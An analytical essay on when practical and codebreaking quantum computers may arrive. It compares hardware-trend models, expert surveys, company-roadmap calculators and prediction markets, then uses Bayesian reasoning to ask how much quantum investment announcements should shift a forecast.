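Decoding has to keep up with the hardware, or unprocessed data piles up and the calculation stalls. Lavasani and colleagues tested neural-network decoders that took a few tenths of a millisecond per cycle. That is fast enough for trapped ions but hundreds of times too slow for superconducting qubits, whose cycles last about a microsecond. Bennink and colleagues report that controlling a large machine could require up to 50 petaflops of ordinary computing power, about that of a large supercomputer, with responses within 20 microseconds.

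**Wiring and cooling** limit superconducting machines in particular. In current designs, most qubits have their own control lines running into the refrigerator, and every line brings in heat. Half a million sets of lines would be too many for one refrigerator, so engineers would have to put more of the electronics inside or link chips in many refrigerators. Such links usually cause more errors than gates on a single chip. Ion machines have a different bottleneck. Helios moves its 98 ions through eight zones, only four of which can run two-qubit gates, and errors that arise while ions wait or move already make up about a third of its error-correction problem.

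Uneven component quality also gets harder to avoid as chips grow. On a 156-qubit chip, IBM reduced logical errors by up to 35 percent by working around the worst components, using a decoder that accounted for which parts were noisy, and discarding some runs (*Error-Corrected Memory and Logic on a Heavy-Hex Superconducting-Qubit Processor* (2026)). A team can learn the faults of 156 qubits, but manufacturing 100,000 would require far more consistent parts.

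Making all the parts work together may be the hardest task. Engineers have demonstrated storage, easy gates, magic states and fast decoding, but mostly in separate experiments or on a very small scale. The machine must also stay calibrated during calculations that last for days. Control settings drift, so Google now uses a learning program to adjust Willow's while the chip runs.

Speed could be a problem even if all the parts work. To finish the FeMoco calculation in five days, a machine would need to complete about 800 operations per second by Proctor and colleagues' measure. Helios completed 303 per second with bare ions, but only about five with error correction.

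## Comparing independent forecasts of the arrival date

Several forecasters who don't build quantum computers have also estimated when they will arrive. Most predict when a machine will break codes, not when one will be practical, because anyone can check whether a machine has factored a number, but people disagree about how useful a quantum computer's answers are.

Even forecasts about codebreaking predict different events. The best-known survey covers factoring a 2,048-bit number in less than 24 hours. A machine built to Gidney's 2025 design would break RSA-2048 in just under a week, which is too slow to count. Other forecasters consider elliptic-curve keys, which take fewer qubits to break. Shaw, chief analyst at the research firm GQI, argues that recent work means these keys will be vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048. On the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will a quantum computer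 running Shor's algorithm (or a similar one)* (2020) covers factoring any of the "RSA numbers", a published set of challenges, the smallest of which has only 330 bits. Averaging the dates for these events would not give a forecast of any of them.

### Extending past trends

The simplest trend to extend is the size of the numbers that quantum computers have factored, but this record means very little because, as Gidney explains, Shor's algorithm succeeds on small numbers however badly the quantum computer works. In an April Fools' paper, he jokingly claimed to have factored every number up to 255, and the method worked just as quickly when he replaced the quantum computer with a random number generator. The record went from 15 to 21 in about ten years, which Cook (2025), in *Extrapolating quantum factoring*, calculates as an increase of about half a bit. At that rate, RSA-2048 would be safe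 for another 40,000 years, though Cook is not entirely serious.

Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, extended trends in the hardware instead. They combined the number of qubits and the error rate into one score, the *generalized logical qubit*, which estimates how many very reliable logical qubits a machine could support using the surface code:

score = *N* × [4 × log(√10 × *p* / *p*ₗ) / log(*p*ₜ / *p*) + 1]⁻²

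where

- *N* is the number of physical qubits
- *p* is the error rate of two-qubit gates
- *p*ₜ is the threshold, about 1 percent
- *p*ₗ is the error rate they want from a logical qubit, one in a billion billion (10⁻¹⁸).

If gates fail once in 1,000 tries, the expression in brackets equals 63, so one generalized logical qubit takes 63², or about 4,000, physical qubits. A 100-qubit chip with that error rate scores 100/4,000, or 0.025. Fractional scores let Sevilla and Riedel compare machines too small to support even one logical qubit. They took a score of 1 as the start of fault tolerance and a score of 4,100 as enough to break RSA-2048. At this error rate, a score of 4,100 requires about 16 million physical qubits.

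They then collected 39 data points on superconducting machines from 2007 to 2020 and kept only those that set a record for qubit count or error rate. For each measure, they fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the records, which assumes that both measures keep improving by a constant percentage a year. They used these lines to calculate when the combined score would reach 4,100. To see how much the answer depended on particular machines, they repeated the process 1,000 times, each time drawing 39 data points at random from the original set, with repeats allowed.

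The forecast's median date for breaking RSA-2048 was early 2050, and 90 percent of its dates fell between mid-2039 and mid-2058. The forecasters therefore put the chance before 2039 at less than 5 percent. They considered the forecast optimistic because they used only the best machines, ignored an apparent trade-off between more qubits and better ones, and assumed that error rates would keep falling exponentially.

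Sevilla and Riedel's model did reasonably well when they tested it on earlier years. Nine of ten record scores from 2016 to 2019 fell within the 90 percent range it gave using only older data. But the typical simulation used only 11 record-setting qubit counts and six record-setting error rates. When they used only data from 2014 onwards, the earliest dates moved much closer.

Hardware has probably fallen behind the forecast's median path since 2020. That path reaches a score of 1 in early 2030, which implies a score of very roughly 0.2 by now, and the fastest 5 percent of paths reach 1 by early 2026. The record score in 2019 was 0.0063. Quantinuum's Helios scores about 0.03 on the same formula, although it uses trapped ions, and a 156-qubit superconducting chip would score 0.04 if its gates failed once in 1,000 tries.

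More efficient algorithms, by contrast, bring the date closer. Gidney's 2025 estimate of under a million physical qubits, at an error rate of 0.1 percent, corresponds to a score of about 250 instead of 4,100, or four fewer doublings. A doubling takes about 1.7 years on the median path, so the date would move from 2050 to about 2043. Allowing for the slower hardware moves it later, to about 2047.

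The smaller target means the estimate of under 5 percent before 2039 is probably too low now. But to break RSA-2048 by the end of 2031, superconducting machines would have to double their score about every five months. A machine with movable atoms and a more efficient code could break it with a much lower score, since the formula assumes the surface code. The formula also requires a very low error rate. If one error in a trillion were acceptable, each logical qubit would take about 1,500 physical qubits instead of 4,000.

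### Surveying experts

Michele Mosca, who devised the inequality for migration deadlines, and Marco Piani have surveyed quantum computing experts every year since 2019 for Canada's Global Risk Institute. In the latest edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (March 2026), 26 experts gave, on average, a 28–49 percent chance of a codebreaking machine within 10 years and a 51–70 percent chance within 15.

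The main question has stayed the same since the first survey. In *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024*, Mosca and Piani (2024) ask how likely it is that someone will build a machine "able to factorize a 2048-bit number in less than 24 hours" within the next 5, 10, 15, 20 and 30 years. Respondents choose one of seven ranges: under 1 percent, 1–5, 5–30, 30–70, 70–95, 95–99 or over 99. Mosca and Piani average the bottoms of the chosen ranges to get the low figure and the tops to get the high one. The gap between 28 and 49 percent therefore comes from the width of the ranges and is not a margin of error. It also does not show most of the disagreement among the experts.

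Ivezic's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), a review with the same title as the survey, gives enough of the counts to reconstruct the ten-year answers:

| Chance within 10 years | 2024 survey (32 experts) | 2025 survey (26 experts) |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 15 | 7 |
| 5–30% | 7 | 6 |
| 30–70% | 5 | 7 |
| Over 70% | 5 | 6 |
| Average, low to high | 19–34% | 28–49% |

The experts agreed more about longer periods. In the 2025 survey, 18 of the 26 (69 percent) put the chance of arrival within 15 years at about even or better, and 92 percent did so for 20 years.

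The *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) gives the high figure for ten years as 31 percent in 2023. It rose by 3 points in 2024 and by 15 in 2025. Ivezic warns that with so few respondents and such wide ranges, a few people changing their answers could move the figure enough to make headlines. This overstates the effect a little, because one person moving from the 5–30 percent range to the 30–70 percent range raises the high figure by only 1.5 points. But the panel also changed. If the 2024 and 2025 panels were separate random samples, a 15-point difference would arise by chance about one time in eight. The comparison is somewhat more reliable than that because many people answered in both years.

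Experts look less optimistic in the latest survey than in the 2019 one if we compare calendar dates. Sevilla and Riedel report that in 2019, 22.7 percent of respondents thought a codebreaking machine was likely or very likely by 2030, and half thought so for 2035. In the latest survey, six of 26 respondents, or 23 percent, gave it more than a 70 percent chance within ten years, or by about 2035. The share confident in a 2035 arrival is now about the same as the share that was confident in 2030. The panels differ, so this is only suggestive. According to Ivezic, Mosca and Piani attribute a dip in the 2022 and 2023 surveys partly to the pandemic's effect on funding and research, and do not think it shows a slowdown in the field.

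Few of the respondents seem to work for companies that build quantum computers. Ivezic counts ten at universities and several more who combine academic and company posts. That leaves at most 16 who could have a tie to a company, and the number employed by a hardware firm is probably much smaller. Some people Mosca and Piani invited in 2024 declined because of their employers' policies. The small number of industry respondents makes the survey more independent of company roadmaps, but it leaves out people who have seen unpublished results. No respondent in the latest survey was based in China.

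Mosca runs evolutionQ, which carries out the survey and sells protection against quantum attacks, so early dates help its business. The company discloses this, and it can't easily influence the views of respondents such as Peter Shor, who devised Shor's algorithm. The choice of whom to invite matters more, because people who doubt that quantum computers will work seldom become leading experts in building them. The latest answers also came before the 2026 papers that estimated codebreaking would take fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, so the same experts might give higher probabilities today.

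### Combining hardware trends with the survey

Gershteyn and Alber (2026), in *Quantum Horizon*, combine a model of hardware progress with expert surveys. They run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation thousands of times with different random inputs and counts how often each result occurs. The hardware part works like this:

1. Start with the largest machines of 2026, which have 1,000–1,200 physical qubits, and let the number double every 1 to 2.5 years.
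2. Take an estimate of how many physical qubits it takes to break the elliptic-curve signatures that protect Bitcoin. Published figures range from 0.5 million to about 320 million.
3. Let that requirement halve every 4 to 20 years as algorithms improve.
4. Find the year in which the two lines cross.
5. Add 2 to 12 years for turning enough raw qubits into a working fault-tolerant machine.

For example, suppose a run starts with 1,200 qubits and a requirement of 10 million, with qubits doubling every 1.75 years and the requirement halving every ten years. The initial gap is 13 doublings and shrinks by 0.67 of a doubling a year, so the qubit count meets the requirement in late 2045. Adding a seven-year delay moves the date to late 2052, close to the middle of the model's results.

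The surveys centre on 2038–40, more than a decade earlier than the other source. Gershteyn and Alber give the two sources equal weight, so the combined forecast has two humps with a dip between them. The median, about 2046, falls in the dip. They acknowledge that this makes it a poor summary and prefer to state the probability that a machine will have arrived, which they put at about one in six by 2035, nearly 30 percent by 2040 and about 60 percent by 2050. Their 80 percent range runs from roughly 2032 to 2060, which leaves about a 10 percent chance of a machine before 2032.

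The figure for 2035 depends heavily on the weight given to the surveys. If *w* is that weight, the combined probability is

*w* × (survey probability) + (1 − *w*) × (hardware probability)

Gershteyn and Alber report a probability of about 8 percent when *w*, the weight given to the survey, is 0.25 and 24 percent when it is 0.75. These results imply a survey probability of 32 percent and a hardware probability of about zero.

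| Weight on surveys | Chance by 2035 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 0% (calculated) |
| 0.25 | 8% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.75 | 24% |
| 1 | 32% (calculated) |

The "one in six" is therefore half the surveys' estimate. The hardware model adds nothing to it because, even with a requirement of 500,000 qubits and the most favourable value for everything else, the lines cross in mid-2033, and the minimum delay of two years moves the date to mid-2035. For anyone who already uses the Global Risk Institute survey, this forecast is not a second piece of evidence for an early machine.

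The two halves also describe different events. The hardware model is about breaking elliptic-curve keys, while the survey is about breaking RSA-2048 within a day, which is harder. If Gershteyn and Alber had used a survey about elliptic curves, its dates would probably be earlier and disagree even more with the hardware model.

Their starting point, the 1,121 qubits of IBM's Condor chip, is also generous, because errors made those qubits of little use. If the example above started from Helios's 98 much better qubits, it would end about five years later, though the delay in step 5 may already account for some of that difference. The length of that delay is an assumption, as Gershteyn and Alber say, and nobody has measured it.

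### Models that start from company roadmaps

The Quantum Economic Advantage calculator, built mainly by researchers at MIT, gives much earlier dates for breaking RSA-2048 encryption: 2028 for the neutral-atom company QuEra, 2033 for IonQ and 2034 for IBM. It takes the number of physical qubits on a company's roadmap, extends it exponentially beyond the roadmap's last date, and divides by the number of physical qubits needed for each logical one. The date it gives is the first year with enough logical qubits to break RSA-2048.

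*Introducing the Quantum Economic Advantage Online Calculator* describes the roadmaps as somewhat over-optimistic, especially QuEra's. In the calculator, QuEra's ratio of physical to logical qubits starts at 100 and falls by 23 percent a year. If breaking RSA-2048 takes about 2,000 logical qubits, QuEra would need roughly 90,000 atoms as physical qubits in 2028. The largest error-correction experiment with neutral atoms has used 448.

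These dates depend on what the companies claim. IBM's roadmap has a machine with 2,000 logical qubits in 2033 or later, so it is not surprising that the calculator has IBM breaking a 2,048-bit key in 2034. If IBM's machine is five years late, the calculator's date will be about five years late as well. The default improvement rate of 23 percent a year also comes from IBM. The calculator's designers derived it from IBM's ratio of about 400 physical qubits per logical qubit in 2023 and its planned ratio of 50 in 2033, then applied the same rate to the other two firms. A fall from 400 to 50 in ten years is about 19 percent a year, so the default is slightly too fast even if IBM keeps to its plan.

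The calculator is more useful for testing a roadmap than for predicting a date. Users can enter their own qubit counts and rates of improvement. Its designers found that dates for Shor's algorithm depend mainly on the number of logical qubits and hardly at all on the quantum computer's speed, because classical computers are so slow at factoring large numbers. For searching a database, where the quantum speedup is much smaller, the computer's speed matters a lot and the dates are far less certain.

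### Prediction platforms and individual forecasters

Metaculus combines forecasts that anyone can submit. In December 2024, 99 forecasters gave a median date of May 2039 for when a quantum computer would first factor an RSA number. The middle half of the forecast ran from mid-2032 to mid-2053, with a 5 percent chance of a date after 2100. By June 2025, the Metaculus estimate had moved to March 2035, with 136 forecasters, and the page listed Gidney's new paper among the key factors. BeInCrypto, a cryptocurrency news site, reported that the forecast had moved from 2052 to 2034.

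The Metaculus question is easier to satisfy than the survey question, because a machine that factored a 330-bit number would count. Yet the Metaculus median was close to the experts' dates for RSA-2048, so the forecasters were either more cautious than the experts or not paying much attention to the smaller numbers that would count. The median moved four years in six months, so it isn't very stable, although Gidney's result was a good reason to change it.

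Some people who work on computer security expect a machine much sooner. In 2023, the cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein estimated a 50 percent chance that a secret quantum computer would break RSA-2048 by 2029 and the same chance that a public one would by 2032, as Bernstein (2026) recalls. He also warned that forecasters commonly ignore improvements in algorithms. He was right, since the estimated resources needed to break RSA-2048 fell twentyfold two years later. The three-year gap between his dates is consistent with the Global Risk Institute survey, in which most of the 22 experts who answered a question about secret research thought it could shift the date by two years or more.

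Ivezic's *Predicting 2030* predicts that RSA-2048 will be broken around 2030, give or take two years. The forecast relies on Gidney's algorithm, better hardware and company roadmaps, especially IBM's. But by Ivezic's own figures, the attack needs 1,000–1,400 logical qubits, five to seven times as many as IBM plans for Starling in 2029. Breaking RSA-2048 in 2030 would therefore require some company to move faster than IBM plans to.

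Project Eleven (2026), which works on protecting cryptocurrencies from quantum attacks, gives 2033 as its baseline, with an optimistic scenario of 2030 and a pessimistic one of 2042. Government agencies have been more cautious. In June 2025, the US Government Accountability Office put a codebreaking machine 10 to 20 years away, according to PostQuantum's *The U.S. GAO Publishes a Quantum Threat Report*. Ivezic reports that Germany's cybersecurity agency expects one within 15 years, possibly within 10 if error-correcting codes improve.

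Ivezic (2025), in *The Trouble with Quantum Computing and Q-Day Predictions*, notes that security vendors have a reason to emphasise early dates, while managers who don't want to pay for a migration prefer late ones. When a demonstration of the Quantum Threat Tracker, a forecasting tool, showed RSA-2048 being broken in 2051, many executives concluded that they had 25 years. Ivezic's consultancy advises clients on quantum threats, so the warning about vendors also applies to Ivezic.

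### Sceptics

The mathematician Gil Kalai thinks large quantum computers will never work. He has argued for many years that noise will prevent machines from creating the highly entangled states that error correction requires. In his view, errors in different qubits are linked in a way engineers can't remove, so at some point adding qubits will stop making a logical qubit more reliable.

Google's and Quantinuum's storage experiments are evidence against Kalai's view, because the error rate fell each time the firms enlarged the code. But neither firm used more than about 100 physical qubits for a logical qubit, so Kalai could still be right about larger codes.

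Some experts in the 2024 survey were cautious for other reasons. One called the chance of breaking RSA within ten years "near-zero", but added that progress could accelerate very suddenly. Another would not put the chance above 50 percent for any period, reasoning that in 20 to 25 years physicists would either have succeeded or have found out what was stopping them. When Mosca and Piani asked what might delay a machine by 30 years or more, respondents worried most about ordinary engineering difficulties and much less about unknown physics.

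Doubts like Kalai's have little effect on near-term forecasts. If someone would otherwise give a codebreaking machine a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2031, but thinks there is a 20 percent chance that Kalai is right, the forecast falls only to 8 percent. The effect is larger for 2050, because most forecasters who ignore Kalai's argument expect a machine to exist by then.

### Faster research through AI

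Sevilla and Riedel's forecast has no term for AI speeding up the research, and neither does Gershteyn and Alber's. Users of the Quantum Economic Advantage calculator can enter faster rates of improvement, but the defaults don't account for AI separately. Some of the surveyed experts may have taken it into account, but they weren't asked to say by how much.

The omission could matter a lot for later dates. In the example where the machine arrived in late 2052, the lines would cross in about 2036 instead of 2045 if AI made both hardware and algorithms improve twice as fast from now on. With the same seven-year delay, the machine would then arrive in 2043. If AI also halved the delay, the machine would arrive in about 2039 or 2040. This example may overstate the effect, because AI will probably help more with algorithms and error-correcting codes than with building factories and refrigerators.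 Even if research went twice as fast, the machine would not arrive by 2031 in this model unless most of the other inputs were favourable too.

### What the forecasts imply for 2031

The table leaves each forecast with its own event. The last column covers the near term where a forecast allows it.

| Forecast | Event | Date or probability | Chance by the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sevilla and Riedel | Superconducting machine breaks RSA-2048 | Median early 2050 | Under 5% |
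| Mosca and Piani | RSA-2048 in under 24 hours | 28–49% within 10 years | Up to 14% by late 2029, in the 2024 survey |
| Gershteyn and Alber | Elliptic curves in one half of the model, RSA-2048 in the other | About 1 in 6 by 2035 | About 10% |
| Quantum Economic Advantage calculator | RSA-2048, if roadmaps hold | 2028, 2033 or 2034 | Depends on QuEra |
| Metaculus, December 2024 | Any RSA number | Median May 2039 | Just under 25% |
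| Bernstein | Public machine breaks RSA-2048 | 50% by 2032 | Just under 50% |
| Ivezic | RSA-2048 | 2030, give or take two years | More likely than not |

For RSA-2048, a figure near 10 percent is easier to defend than one near 50. The higher figures depend on hardware improving several times faster than it has so far, and faster than IBM plans. The figure should be somewhat higher for elliptic-curve keys, especially if the low estimates for neutral atoms are right.

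Forecasts of a useful machine are more optimistic but much vaguer. Forrester's *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely* states its conclusion in the title. In early 2026, prices on the prediction market Kalshi implied roughly a 40 percent chance of a useful quantum computer by 2030. S&P Global (2026) found that 35.8 percent of IT leaders expected quantum computing to produce material business value within one to three years and another 27.5 percent within three to five, for a total of 63 percent by about 2031. But few IT leaders can judge the hardware, and S&P Global notes that their answers match most companies' roadmaps, which may be where they got them. A firm could also get "business value" from a quantum computer that costs more to run than its answers are worth.

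The codebreaking forecasts can also help estimate when a practical machine will arrive. A computer that can break RSA-2048 would have more than 1,000 logical qubits and could run billions of operations, roughly what the harder chemistry problems require. It would probably be practical for something, unless it was extremely slow or expensive. The chance of a practical machine by the end of 2031 should therefore be at least close to the chance of a codebreaking one, or around 10 percent. How much higher it should be depends on whether a smaller machine such as Starling could earn more than it costs to run, which the codebreaking forecasts don't cover.

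## Updating a forecast on the investment

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a practical machine by the end of 2031 at 25 percent, between the 10 percent that the codebreaking forecasts support and the 40 percent or so on Kalshi. The forecaster then reads that IBM plans to spend $10 billion, and can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, to work out how far the estimate should move.

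The rule is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 25 percent chance is odds of 1 to 3. The rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. If IBM were twice as likely to spend the money when a practical machine is near as when it isn't, the ratio would be 2 and the odds would rise to 2 to 3, a probability of 40 percent. If IBM were equally likely to spend it either way, the ratio would be 1 and the forecast would not change.

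### Evidence at one remove

A firm's spending on quantum computing is only indirect evidence of when practical machines will arrive. It indicates what managers expect, and their expectations are an imperfect guide to what will happen. Juries face the same difficulty with witnesses. *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence* gives the example of a fallible witness who places the defendant at the scene of a crime. The jury has to judge how likely it is that the defendant was there before it can use the testimony to judge guilt.

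The following numbers are invented, but they show how the two steps combine:

- If managers expect a practical machine by the end of 2031, the chance that the firm spends heavily is 0.9. If they don't, it is still 0.5, because the firm has other reasons to spend.
- If a machine really will exist by then, the chance that managers expect it is 0.8. If not, it is 0.4, because managers are often too optimistic.

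If the machine is near, the chance of heavy spending is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.82. If it isn't, the chance is 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.66. The likelihood ratio is 0.82/0.66, or about 1.24, which moves the forecast from 25 percent to about 29 percent.

The forecast changes little because the forecaster should already have expected the spending, which had a 70 percent chance of happening on these numbers. A decision not to spend would have been more surprising and would have lowered the forecast to 15 percent.

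A commitment that makes sense only if the machine comes early, such as a large order for parts, is better evidence. Suppose a firm has a 0.5 chance of making such a commitment if its managers expect the machine soon and a 0.05 chance if they don't. The likelihood ratio is then 0.41/0.23, or about 1.8, and the forecast rises to 37 percent.

Even a forecaster who knew exactly what the managers believed could not raise the forecast much more. The ratio would be 0.8/0.4 = 2, which gives a forecast of 40 percent. With these inputs, no commitment by a single firm could justify a higher forecast, whether it cost $1 billion or $100 billion, because the managers themselves might be wrong.

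### When spending would be strong evidence

The table varies the inputs. Each pair gives the probability if the condition holds, then the probability if it doesn't.

| Case | Firm spends, if managers expect a near machine or not | Managers expect one, if it is near or not | Likelihood ratio | 25% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary budget | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.4 | 1.24 | 29% |
| Date-dependent commitment | 0.5, 0.05 | 0.8, 0.4 | 1.78 | 37% |
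| Ordinary budget, very optimistic managers | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.7 | 1.10 | 27% |
| Ordinary budget, well-informed managers | 0.9, 0.5 | 0.9, 0.1 | 1.59 | 35% |
| Date-dependent commitment, well-informed managers | 0.5, 0.05 | 0.9, 0.1 | 4.79 | 61% |

Investment is strong evidence only in the last row, where managers are usually right and would rarely make the commitment unless they expected an early machine. A company ordering its tenth factory of a familiar kind might meet both conditions, but quantum firms probably don't meet the first. They have a poor record of predicting useful results, so the row for very optimistic managers is at least as plausible as the rows for well-informed ones.

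The updated forecast also depends on the starting estimate. An ordinary budget raises an estimate of 10 percent to 12 percent, while a date-dependent commitment raises it to 17 percent.

### Counting the same news twice

A forecaster who starts from a survey of experts may already have counted the investment, because the experts read the news and some of them work with the firms. If the experts used the ratio of 1.24 to raise their estimate from about 21 percent to 25 percent, a forecaster who applies it again and moves to 29 percent has counted the same evidence twice. Only spending that the experts did not foresee should move the forecast again. IBM's $10 billion plan came out after the latest Global Risk Institute survey, but most respondents would have expected IBM to keep spending heavily.

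Adding up evidence from several firms causes a similar problem. A forecaster can correctly multiply the firms' likelihood ratios only if each firm's managers reached their own judgement from separate evidence. In practice, they read the same papers on error correction. If they all share one expectation and differ only in whether they act on it, each further announcement helps show what that expectation is, but not whether it is right. Schum and Kelly (1973), in *A Problem in Cascaded Inference*, worked out likelihood ratios for several unreliable sources that report on the same event. The table applies this to the inputs for an ordinary budget, starting from 25 percent.

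| Firms that announce spending | Each judges separately | All share one expectation | The rest copy the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 50% | 38% | 29% |
| 10 | 74% | 40% | 29% |

Ten investment announcements could justify confidence in a near-term machine or almost no change to the forecast, depending on how the firms decided to invest.

Copying can be rational. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) describes three people, Ann, Bob and Carol, who decide in turn whether to adopt something. Each has a private hint that is right more often than not, and each can see the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. Ann follows her hint. If she adopts and Bob's hint is also good, he adopts too. If his is bad, the two hints cancel out and he tosses a coin. If both adopt, Carol should adopt whatever her own hint is,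 because Ann's must have been good and Bob's probably was. Others therefore can't infer Carol's hint from her choice, and the same is true of everyone after her.

If each hint is right 70 percent of the time, the first two adoptions together have a likelihood ratio of about 3, and a hundred more adoptions add no evidence. The whole group makes the wrong choice about one time in four. Quantum firms with laboratories keep getting new hints from their own experiments, so they are not quite in Carol's position. Investors who can't assess the hardware are much closer to it.

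Managers may also copy one another to protect their careers. Scharfstein and Stein (1990) showed in *Herd Behavior and Investment* that managers who worry about their reputations can have good reason to ignore what they know and follow others. A manager who backs the same technology as every competitor looks unlucky if it fails, and avoids looking incompetent for missing it if it succeeds.

The recent surge in investment shows signs of shared causes. Zabelin and Allaway (2026), in *Bit by Qubit*, a report from the data company PitchBook, attribute it to progress in error correction, competition between governments and the arrival of large institutional investors. They write that the arrival of investors such as BlackRock and JPMorgan "validates" quantum computing as an investment, which may well be true for other fund managers. But if BlackRock invested because of the error-correction results,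 a forecaster who has already counted those results should give its decision very little weight.

Bikhchandani and colleagues add that this kind of agreement is fragile, because people who are following the crowd can change their minds after learning only a little new information. Quantum shares behave somewhat like this. *Rigetti Falls 5% After CEO Admits Quantum Can't Yet Prove ROI* (Moadel, 2026) reports that Rigetti's shares fell 5 percent on November 12, 2026, after its chief executive acknowledged that quantum computing could not yet prove a return on investment. The remark should not have surprised anyone who had read the companies' own risk warnings. D-Wave's shares also fell 5 percent, and IonQ's fell 8 percent. A bad inflation report also contributed to the declines.

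### Firms that make no announcement

Firms announce new quantum programmes but rarely announce that they considered investing and decided against it, so a forecaster who collects announcements will see mostly decisions to invest. With the inputs for an ordinary budget, a decision not to spend has a likelihood ratio of 0.18/0.34, or 0.53. If the firms made their judgements independently, one such decision would cancel out about three announcements of new spending.

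Firms that leave the field attract less attention than firms that enter it. In 2019, Scientific American listed Alibaba and Baidu among the large companies doing their own quantum research. Both gave up their quantum laboratories around the end of 2023 and donated the equipment to Chinese research institutions. McKinsey's 2026 estimate of industry spending still includes Alibaba.

A forecaster could correct for this by listing the firms before looking at their decisions. For example, they could take the 50 largest technology firms and count how many have a quantum hardware programme, how many never started one and how many have closed one. Many firms that never started one will have had no reason to consider it, so their absence is weaker evidence than a deliberate refusal.

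### Money as a cause of progress

Spending can change when a practical quantum computer arrives, even if it is poor evidence of the date. If IBM's board had tossed a coin to decide whether to spend its $10 billion, forecasters would learn nothing from the decision about how close a practical machine was. But the money would still pay for engineers and equipment, and would probably make the machine arrive sooner.

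Forecasts that extend hardware trends already include some of the effect of investment, because budgets were growing while the hardware improved. According to Zabelin and Allaway, venture investment in quantum computing rose from about $100 million in 2016 to $3.9 billion in 2025, doubling every 1.7 years, or every 2.2 years excluding the record final year. The largest calculation that Quantinuum's machines could complete doubled every 1.4 years, and the largest that IBM's could complete doubled every 2.1 years. These figures don't prove that the money caused the progress, and they omit what IBM and Google spent on their own laboratories. But anyone who extends the hardware trend to 2035 is probably assuming that funding will keep growing.

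Much of the money is too recent to have affected today's machines. Preqin's *National initiatives push quantum investing to the next level* reports that investors have provided $21.7 billion in quantum venture capital since 2017, including $10.5 billion in the 18 months to June 2026. A new chip takes years to design, make and test, so the results of that spending should appear mainly from 2028 onwards. This is a good reason to expect somewhat faster progress than the past trend.

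The investment is probably not enough to make a large machine arrive soon. Broad scientific use requires about ten more doublings of the qubit count, which would take until late 2036 at one doubling a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each doubling of the money makes research 30 percent faster. One doubling would then bring the date forward to the second half of 2034. Getting there by the end of 2031 would require research to go twice as fast, which would take about six times the money, starting now. Startups' fundraising did grow about sixfold in 2025, but most of that money is probably unspent, and startups do only part of the field's research.

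### The National Academies' warning

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, argued in 2019 that progress would depend on early sales. In the chip industry, sales of each generation of products had paid for research on the next and attracted talented people to do it. The Academies called this a "virtuous cycle" and found that it had not yet begun for quantum computing. To start it, someone would have to find a commercial use for small, noisy machines or make a breakthrough that allowed much better ones.

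If the earliest profitable use required far more qubits, investors might give up before anyone could build a machine that large. Funding would level off or fall, a stage that startups call the "valley of death". In a severe case, researchers would leave and the field would get such a bad reputation that it made little progress for a long time. The National Academies thought funding would probably suffer if no commercially useful machine existed by the mid- to late 2020s.

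Scientific American reported in 2019 that some researchers feared a "quantum winter", like the slumps that followed earlier excitement about AI. For a while in 2023, they seemed to be right. McKenzie, in *Why you shouldn't be worried about talk of a 'quantum winter'*, cites figures showing that private investment in quantum technology fell from $2.2 billion in 2022 to $1.2 billion in 2023, including an 80 percent drop in the United States. McKenzie attributes the fall to inflated expectations and slowing economies. Zabelin and Allaway's figures, which cover only venture capital for quantum computing, show a fall of just 11 percent.

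Investment then reached record levels. Quantinuum's stock-market listing alone raised $1.68 billion in June 2026 (Lazarus, 2026, *Why BlackRock, Nvidia, and Temasek are betting billions on quantum computing*).

So far, the National Academies have been right about sales but wrong, or at least early, about funding. TechCentral.ie's *Quantum computing is reaching a commercial turning point, study finds* (2026) reports from McKinsey's figures that quantum computing companies' revenue passed $1 billion for the first time in 2025. Startups raised roughly ten times that amount in the same year. Funding therefore depends on investors' expectations rather than on sales, as the National Academies thought it would have to, and those expectations can change faster than a base of paying customers.

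Startups have also become more dependent on private investors. McKinsey found that public sources provided a third of startup investment in 2024 but only 3 percent in 2025. The National Academies thought government money might be essential if commercial interest faded. GAO's *Quantum Computing* (2026) reports that the US government spends only about $200 million a year on quantum computing, about a twentieth of the venture capital invested worldwide in 2025. QED-C's *Advancing Quantum Computing Toward Practical Applications Through Government Industry Engagement* gives a larger figure of $7.6 billion for US commitments since 2019, but that covers all quantum research. The recent awards under the CHIPS Act would help, but they are not a yearly budget.

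A collapse in funding would probably affect progress in the 2030s more than in the near term, since IBM and Google don't rely on outside investors and several startups have years of cash. If investors lost interest in 2028, companies would still build most of the machines due in 2029 and 2030, but they might not build the successors.

### What money can and cannot speed up

In mid-2018 the National Academies estimated that a machine for codebreaking or advanced chemistry would need about 16 doublings of the qubit count and 9 halvings of the error rate, starting from 24 qubits with a 5 percent error rate. Quantinuum's Helios, with 98 qubits and an error rate of about 0.08 percent, is 2 doublings and 6 halvings past that starting point. Better algorithms and error-correcting codes have removed the need for about 4 more doublings, judging by the Department of Energy's requirement of 100,000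 qubits for broad scientific use. Eight years of rising budgets have therefore reduced error rates far more than they have increased qubit counts in the best machines.

Money should help with the supply of parts. *Quantum's Industrial Moment* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a vicious circle. Quantum firms buy too few specialised lasers, refrigerators and chips for suppliers to invest in making them, so the parts stay expensive and slow to arrive, which holds back demand. Less than 12 percent of US federal quantum funding has gone to such parts and the means of making them. A few large orders could break the circle within several years.

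Helium-3 will be harder to buy in large quantities. Dilution refrigerators need this rare gas, and most of it comes from the slow decay of tritium made for nuclear weapons. A higher price won't speed up that decay, though engineers may be able to design refrigerators that use less of the gas.

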